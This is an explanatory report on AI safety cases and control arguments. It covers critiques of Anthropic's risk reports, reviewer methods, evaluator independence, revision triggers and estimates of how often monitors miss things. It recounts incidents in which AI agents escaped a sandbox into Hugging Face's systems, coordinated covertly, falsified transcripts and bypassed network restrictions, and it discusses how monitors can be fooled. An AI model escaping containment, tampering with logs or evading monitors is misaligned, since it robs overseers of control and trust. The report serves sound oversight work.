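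METR also criticised the reasoning about training and safeguards. Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning as a source of misalignment, though other stages of training could also produce it. METR thought Opus 4.6 differed too much from its predecessor for the older model's good record to be strong evidence. Anthropic also argued that people or monitors would notice models passing harmful messages to one another. METR replied that a message might look harmless to a person and still make other models, including the monitors, misbehave.

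Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The two significant ones concerned the focus on reinforcement learning and the failure to specify which abilities sabotage would require. METR kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the weak evidence on hidden reasoning. It also kept its complaint that Anthropic had removed the pilot's requirement to re-examine the argument if a rival developer used Claude on a large scale.

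METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its monitoring and extend it from 10% of activity towards 100%. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall rating if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to launch a model does not have that evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

By April 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it had dropped more of the argument from inability and relied mainly on the model's limited ability to act covertly and without practice. It still rated the risk "very low". Safeguards now mattered more, because a model's difficulty hiding its actions reduces risk only if someone is monitoring them. Anthropic had extended its monitoring since February but, as described earlier, had only moderate confidence in it and had only partly tested it.

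In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and the worsening evidence supports the change. In February Anthropic had argued that if its earlier models had consistently pursued bad goals, it would probably have seen warning signs. Since then it had learned of the break-ins during tests, one of them seven months late, and of the unmonitored sub-agents. These incidents are weak evidence of bad goals, but they make it harder to argue that Anthropic would have noticed warning signs.

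The size of the increase is unknown without numbers, but the change shows that the rating can go up. Earlier, between the pilot and February, it stayed the same even though seven of the supporting ratings fell.

### Mowshowitz's objections to the August report

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the August argument assumes too much about what Anthropic would notice. His main objections are that a capable model might recognise the tests of covert ability, that misalignment the testers miss might also get past the safeguards, and that staff who tolerate minor misalignment might not react to a dangerous kind.

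Anthropic partly concedes the points about covert ability and undetected misalignment by expressing doubt about its own claims on both. That is honest, but it does not make the evidence stronger. A better answer would be a red-team result on monitors that do not depend on the model revealing its aims.

The February report supports his point about staff. In it, Anthropic says that its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to catastrophe, and that it had not evaluated how well such investigations catch misaligned models. The company with the coding agent could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which actions will end the deployment, then using an unannounced attack to check that staff do end it.

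### How far the control evidence carries the conclusions

A control argument has to hold even if the model is hostile, and the February conclusion would not hold under that assumption. Anthropic could no longer rely on its claims about training and the alignment assessment. The claim that the model could not fool the assessment would not help either, because that claim serves only to make the assessment believable. Anthropic could rely only on the model's limited abilities and on safeguards that it calls "relatively modest" and rates as weak on three of the eight routes.

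Anthropic says that its case on most routes to harm relies on its expectations from training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and its findings about ability, and that a substantial change in any one could raise the risk substantially. Combining several kinds of evidence is reasonable, and for Opus 4 the evidence that the model lacked the necessary abilities was good enough that modest safeguards were probably adequate. The control evidence helped most with long plans, where the chance of detection grows with each action even if the rate per action is low, and with damage that Anthropic could undo after catching it.

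Since then the argument from inability has weakened with each model, and the safeguard tests have not made up for it. By August the conclusion depended heavily on the models being bad at hiding and on Anthropic responding to what it caught. Neither the February detection rates nor the later partial tests measure how often the whole system fails against a strong red team. "Low" may well be the right rating, but it is still largely a judgement about the models' goals and how well they can hide them.

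### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable argument, with a rating for each route to harm and an outside review that disputes individual claims. Their closest equivalents are mostly requirements that staff write certain documents, such as OpenAI's Safeguards Reports and the safety cases that both companies call for. Outsiders can read these requirements but can't check whether a particular model meets them.

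OpenAI's technical accounts of its monitoring contain facts that Anthropic's reports mostly lack, such as how much the monitoring adds to computing costs. But they describe how the safeguards work without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. METR's Frontier Risk Report is closer to a common assessment, because it draws on private information from all three companies and Meta. METR, an outside organisation, writes that assessment itself, whereas in Anthropic's reports the developer makes the argument and METR looks for flaws in it.

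## Having the case reviewed

The company with the coding agent also needs a critic like METR, because the people who wrote its safety case chose the assumptions and probably want the agent to be deployed.

### What a reviewer does

A reviewer starts from the top claim, that the chance of a leak is below 0.1%, and tries to trace each of the six claims beneath it to a log, a document or a test result. Some claims turn out to have no evidence behind them. For example, the only support for "someone acts on every alarm" may be a policy that tells staff to do so. Other claims are broader than their evidence, as when a claim covers both the monitor and the human reviewers but only the monitor was tested.

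The reviewer then searches for defeaters, ideally before reading the company's own list. A reviewer who reads that list first tends to check the company's answers and forget to look for defeaters it leaves out.

The reviewer should also ask for the logs of all 300 attempts under the strict setting, along with any that the judge excluded or the team abandoned, and score them without seeing the company's scores. If the scoring program had recorded two leaks as harmless, a reviewer who checked a random 60 of the 300 attempts would miss both 64% of the time (240/300 × 239/299). With so few attempts, it is worth checking them all.

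Next, the reviewer repeats the calculations behind the decision. Two successes in 300 raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1.0% to 2.1%. If the chance that the agent attempts a leak is 5%, as the company's experts think, the overall risk rises from 0.05% to 0.104%, and the deployment no longer passes. The reviewer should also vary the assumptions, since a modest correlation between attempts would have the same effect.

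The review ends with a written record of what the reviewer checked, what the company would not or could not supply, which doubts remain, and what would change the verdict.

### Expressing confidence

One way to express the remaining doubt is to put a number on it. Suppose the company runs enough new attacks to argue that it meets its limit, and the reviewer estimates the chance that each claim is false:

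| Claim | Main remaining doubt | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The company identified the ways data could leak | A route nobody listed | 5% |
| The red team was at least as good as the agent | The agent attacks better | 20% |
| The test resembled the deployment | Unfamiliar kinds of work | 5% |
| The failure rate is low enough | Correlated attempts | 5% |
| Someone acts on alarms in time | Slow responses at night | 3% |
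| The safeguards stay as tested | Changes missing from the log | 2% |

If these doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six claims are true is about 65%. If the reviewer doesn't know how the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of all six doubts, and the upper limit is 100% minus the 20% doubt about the red team.

The company can use this calculation to decide where to work next. Halving the doubt about the red team would help more than removing the last two doubts entirely. The calculation can also be used to estimate the overall risk of a leak. If that risk is 0.1% when all six claims are true and 5% when any is false, the overall risk is about 1.8% (0.65 × 0.1% + 0.35 × 5%), and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that a claim is false.

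The objection to such numbers is that nobody can check them. No record exists of how often red teams turn out weaker than the models they imitate, so the 20% is one person's impression. A reviewer who put it at 5% would get 77% for the whole argument, and one who put it at 50% would get 41%. The result also depends on how the company drew its diagram. If the company splits the claim about the test into three smaller ones and the reviewer gives each a 5% doubt, the 65% drops to 59% with no new evidence. A company can also negotiate over a percentage more easily than it can argue away a specific doubt.

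The alternative is to list the unresolved defeaters. The reviewer might report that the review raised 14 doubts, the company refuted 11, and three remain, including the doubt about the red team. The people who approve the deployment then know which doubts they are accepting. But refuting 11 of the 14 doubts does not justify 79% confidence, because any one of the remaining three could invalidate the case. A short list may also only mean that nobody looked hard, so the list should come with an account of the search.

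A sensible report on the coding agent would give numbers for what the tests measured and list the remaining doubts. It could also state how large each doubt would have to be to change the decision, as with the experts' 5%.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

The Nimrod safety case had a reviewer, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which was its independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report found that QinetiQ had never clarified its role and had signed off the manufacturer's work without reading the reports. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this. The safety case missed the danger that killed 14 people.

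A year without trouble doesn't show that an AI agent is safe, because a hostile agent waiting for a good opportunity would have the same record. The developer will still be tempted to assume the agent is safe, so it should agree with the reviewer in writing on what the review must cover. It should also ask for the raw results that the reviewer rescored, as proof that the review took place.

According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm their writers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may start to think like an advocate, looking for the harmless explanation of an ambiguous log instead of asking how likely each explanation is. The objection is strongest if the company would go ahead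 whatever the safety case concluded. An honest estimate that the risk is 3% would then be more useful than a strained argument that it is below 0.1%, because the estimate would at least help the company choose its next safeguard.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already does what Greenblatt wants, because engineers use it to gather evidence about risk throughout development. But the Nimrod's safety case came from the same engineering tradition, so their reply shows only that a good process can avoid the problem. A better reply is that someone has to interpret the evidence with or without a safety case. Whether 300 failed attempts are reassuring depends on assumptions about the red team and the test, and a reviewer can challenge those assumptions more easily once they are written down.

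The company can also ask someone to write a risk case, which argues that the agent is dangerous. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines on training serves this purpose. Feakins and colleagues are wary of risk cases because authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have rejected them, and because their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But neither reason shows that a reviewer would be worse off with both arguments to compare.

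### Safe by design or safe because nobody found a fault

Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that, in AI safety cases, developers present their failure to find problems with a finished model as the reason it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development. The engineers also test it, for instance by checking what happens when it hits a bird, but the test is one step among many.

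A case built this way would begin before training. It might record why the developer removed certain material from the training data, or whether managers considered the risks of a design that made the model's reasoning harder to read. It would also cover the developer's safety culture, which Feakins and colleagues think matters more as models become more capable. They add that if AI developers adopt none of these methods, they can no longer justify safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries.

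One reply is that engine designers know which decisions make an engine safe, while nobody can yet say which features of training prevent a model from scheming. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. Red-team results are also more than an absence of noticed faults, because the team tries to cause faults and the results put a bound on how often it would succeed.

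This reply is convincing about the model but less so about the safeguards, which consist largely of ordinary software, permissions and staff procedures. The company with the coding agent can decide at the start that the agent will never be able to open outside connections or edit the monitor, and explain those decisions in the safety case. If the company only patches what the red team finds, the criticism applies in full.

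### Company staff and outside evaluators

Staff know the system best and can see everything, but they work for people who want to launch it. OpenAI tries to offset this with guidelines that give several senior leaders a veto over training runs. Mowshowitz would like the board and members of the technical staff to have one too, so that the power to object is not limited to a single level of management.

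Outside evaluators have less to lose from an unfavorable verdict, but also less time and access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit. They had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Reviewers who rely on models this way need to check the output for the same reasons developers do.

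METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks last summer reviewing OpenAI's internal monitoring, with one researcher each. They found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. Under these terms, an outsider reading a summary that mentioned no vulnerabilities could not tell whether the full report described any.

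### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic described the access as "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Evaluators would observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access could let someone reviewing a control argument see whether staff act on alarms, which is hard to learn from documents.

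Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

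Anthropic and Accenture already do business together. When they formed a joint business group in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture had agreed to a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). On the day Anthropic announced its choice of evaluator, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that, for evaluators to be independent, AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition about other business.

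In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the standard warning about conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. Research on financial auditing finds that such incentives systematically bias auditors towards management's view. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about evaluators who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there.

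Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work, whereas a small evaluator that depended on one client might not be. But Accenture would also be risking its consulting business with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and others have also questioned the independence of the nonprofit METR because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

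### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and the assessors have published others:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
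| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, probably, the monitor | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Described only as "deep access" |

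The planned test of the monitor is closest to what a control argument needs, but OpenAI has agreed to it only provisionally. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the investigations will be valuable. He also thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing and must approve each team member.

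Contact with staff is the most disputed restriction. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators rely on employees to tell them what they are missing, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

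The restriction matters more because in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Both co-wrote the red-team procedure described at the start. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to tell a reviewer that a monitor had been off.

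### Control over what evaluators publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic says the sources' account does not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI says it wants confidential information redacted but does not seek to approve the full text.

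Some secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker can use a published flaw in a monitor until someone fixes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before findings are published. But to judge the risk, a reader may need the details that a company most wants to protect.

The November agreements handle this better than the summer pilot did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee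 of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders have the least other evidence about those models.

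## Keeping the case valid during use

The company's evidence applies to one version of the coding agent, one set of safeguards and one way of using them. Any of these can change during the 90 days. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which changes would require it to reopen the safety case.

### Triggers for revision

A useful trigger specifies something that staff or software can observe, what happens as soon as they observe it, and what the company must show before work resumes. For the coding agent, the list might be:

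| Change | How the company notices | What happens at once | What the company needs before going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent, or further training | The version number differs from the one in the claim | Staff keep using the old version | A new control evaluation with fresh elicitation |
| Wider permissions or a new tool | A daily scan finds access that is not on the list | The company blocks the new access | Red-team attempts that use the new access |
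| Changed monitor, including its threshold and instructions | The settings differ from the tested ones | The company restores the tested settings | Fresh attacks on the new monitor and its reviewers together |
| Fall in coverage | Server records show more than 10 tasks a day that the monitor did not read | The company suspends that kind of task | The cause, and a review of every unread task |
| New incident | Staff confirm an attempt to get past a safeguard, here or at another user of the same model | Every copy stops | An investigation, and approval from someone outside the team |

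Triggers work badly if they depend on the judgement of the people they are meant to constrain. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. But the person who decides whether an integration increases the risk may be the one who wants it. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, but the coding agent's deployment would be over before the first six-monthly check.

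A finding about capability can be a trigger too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended the requirement to everything its Astra model does with tools after determining that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company with the coding agent could require a stronger red team if the agent's score on a test of covert action rose above a set level.

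Numerical thresholds are compromises. The limit of 10 unread tasks a day allows for crashed servers and late logs, but it also permits up to 900 unread tasks over the 90 days, which is too many if the agent can predict which tasks will go unread.

Small changes can also add up. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, so establishing a guarantee once isn't enough. A company should therefore compare its current system with the one it tested, rather than with last week's version. OpenAI recommends that AI red teams continually try to break the most important guarantees.

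Such repeat tests can be smaller than the original, but they detect only large deteriorations. If a changed monitor lets through 3% of attacks, 100 fresh independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that succeeds (1 − 0.97^100). If it lets through 1%, the chance is only 63%. The company can use a quick test of this size to check whether something has broken, but not to renew its original bound on the failure rate.

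Changes can also happen within a single task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment of its model's intent at the start of the July test. He argues that a long task can create new risks as the model gains abilities (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Each such change should prompt a review of what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. Similarly, the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only in use. For the coding agent, obtaining a password nobody gave it could be enough reason to pause the task.

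### Estimating what the monitor misses

Most of these triggers concern changes that the company can see directly. A monitor can also get worse without any visible change, because the agent's work has shifted or the agent has learned what the monitor overlooks. The flags alone won't reveal this, so the company has to review a random sample of the tasks that the monitor did not flag.

Under the strict setting, the monitor leaves about 9,500 tasks a day unflagged. If people review a random 1% of these, they read 95 tasks a day, which takes about 24 hours of work. In 30 days they read 2,850 out of 285,000. Suppose they look for minor rule-breaking, such as editing files outside the assigned project, and find 3 cases. Each case in the sample represents about 100 in the whole, so the monitor missed an estimated 300. If it correctly flagged 700 others in the same month, it missed about 30% of the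 total:

300 / (300 + 700) = 30%

With only 3 cases, the estimate is rough. The 95% upper bound is about 775 missed cases, or 53% of the total. Even if the reviewers had found none, the monitor could have missed about 300.

The reviewers will also miss some cases. If they recognise only three quarters of the rule-breaking they read, the estimate rises from 300 to 400. OpenAI has the same problem with the random 5% of cleared activity that it sends for a second review, because a model does that review. The estimate omits any rule-breaking that both layers miss. The sample also provides no estimate for large training runs or internal coding, which skip the first layer. To cover those, OpenAI would have to sample the activity that the model reviewer clears.

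The company could find more cases for the same effort by sampling higher-scoring tasks at a higher rate. In the invented figures used earlier, about 1,500 tasks a day score between 30 and 50, just below the strict threshold, and 8,000 score lower. The company might review 65 from the first group and 30 from the second. Each case found in the first group would then represent about 23 cases, and each one in the second about 267. But a well disguised attack would probably get a low score, so the company should keep sampling the second group.

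The company is unlikely to find a single missed attempt to leak data through random review, but it can use the review to measure how often its monitor misses minor rule-breaking and compare that rate with the control evaluation. A 30% miss rate would not disprove a failure rate below 1% for leaks, since other safeguards may stop a leak and the two kinds of behaviour differ. But the company should be able to explain such a large difference before it continues.

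### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. The test was safe only if the sandbox held or someone noticed a breakout and stopped it in time, and neither happened.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had validated the sandbox, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. The agents also found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The earlier validation was evidence about known weaknesses and the attackers the testers had in mind.

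OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most internal coding, but not in these evaluations. A company-wide coverage figure could therefore have been high even though none of the riskiest work was monitored. OpenAI also left other safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that customers get, so evidence from customer use would have been a very poor guide to how models behave in these evaluations.

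The failures also clustered in one part of the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An average over all the tasks would have hidden this. A company that starts giving its agent tasks the agent can't complete should treat that as a change in the setting.

Staff did see warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using the improvised message channel and reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the compromised service offline and rebuilt it. The response leaders did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents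 were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, after a further alert.

If OpenAI had had a rule to stop the run after any unauthorised internet access, the observation in May would have triggered it about six weeks before the breach. Without hindsight, an alert about hacking during a test of hacking skills may look like the test working as intended, which could explain the decision in June. This is a reason to set the rule in advance, before an alert occurs and someone finds a plausible explanation for it.

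METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. Because the agents shared discoveries and took on work for one another, treating each agent as a separate trial in a safety case would have led to a badly wrong estimate of the risk.

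The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. Most of the evidence in a control argument comes from transcripts, from the failure rate to the random review of unflagged tasks. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately receive. METR did not check that claim, because OpenAI's report and planned fixes were outside the scope of the investigation. The company with the coding agent should keep a second record of the agent's actions, somewhere the agent cannot reach, and compare it with the transcripts.

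OpenAI is now writing triggers based on severity, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaches of another company's security. The new procedure also clarifies who may pause or end an activity and who may let it resume. Developers cannot simply copy their triggers from the law. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the policy commentator Mackenzie Arnold thinks the July incident would not have been reportable under California, New York or Illinois law.

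### Replaying the incident

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In October, it reported that when it replayed the recorded activity through its strengthened monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

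This result is useful evidence, because a monitor that missed the incident even on a second viewing should not have been trusted. It also suggests that the agents' reasoning and actions contained enough signs for a monitor to catch them. OpenAI should keep the recording and run it again whenever the monitor changes.

A fresh test would still be much stronger evidence. OpenAI knew what the monitor had to find, and while investigating the incident it had used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to find such behaviour. If the monitor in the replay included those improvements, the incident was practice material, like the attacks the blue team has already seen. The replay also tested only one incident. A monitor that catches 5% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching this one, so one success in one trial shows, at 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least 5%.

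The incident also gave the monitor unusually many chances to notice something, because hundreds of agents worked for days. A single agent making one quiet attempt would give it very few. The agents recorded in July were not trying to get past this monitor and could not react to it, whereas a red team in a fresh test could study it and change its approach.

The 30-hour figure also depends on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. "More than 30 hours" suggests that OpenAI counted from a later event. If so, a reviewer would want to know whether the monitor also reacted when the agents first reached the internet.

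Most importantly, the replay tested only whether there would have been an alert, not whether staff would have acted on it. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene, and 30 hours would have been plenty if they had acted. But staff had received an alert in June and let the run continue.

### The September incident and the pause

A real incident soon tested both the monitor and the response when, on 20 September, a model in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, even though OpenAI had strengthened its isolation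 after July, but the monitoring system did flag the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's August rule gave them only 30 minutes to rule out a real breach. A replay could not have revealed this failure because it doesn't require staff to stop a live run.

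The delay did little harm because the model was only looking for the answer to a search task. At its usual pace, the coding agent could do more than 1,000 further tasks in two and a half hours. ITHome reports that OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, without relying on each project to have its own shutdown mechanism. This solves the problem of slow shutdown, but someone still has to give the command or decide beforehand which alerts will trigger it automatically.

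The September incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody had prepared the monitor for it, and it tested detection and response together. But it is a single case, and OpenAI learned of it because the monitor caught it. Any breaches the monitor missed that month would not appear in OpenAI's account. To estimate how many there were, OpenAI would need to review a random sample of unflagged activity or use a red team whose attempts it can count.

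OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models for 11 days. Its conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the breach. It also abandoned the model involved, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Closing the latest gap is therefore weak evidence that no others remain, and the extra red-teaming matters more.

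Neither condition required OpenAI to establish why the model had looked for a way out. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A company can restart sooner if its argument rests on containment, but it should then assume that the model will try again.

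The company with the coding agent would lose about 110,000 tasks in an 11-day pause, or $2.2 million at $20 a task. If its estimate of the agent's usefulness ignores the possibility of such a pause, its managers will have a strong reason to explain away the first alert that should stop the deployment.
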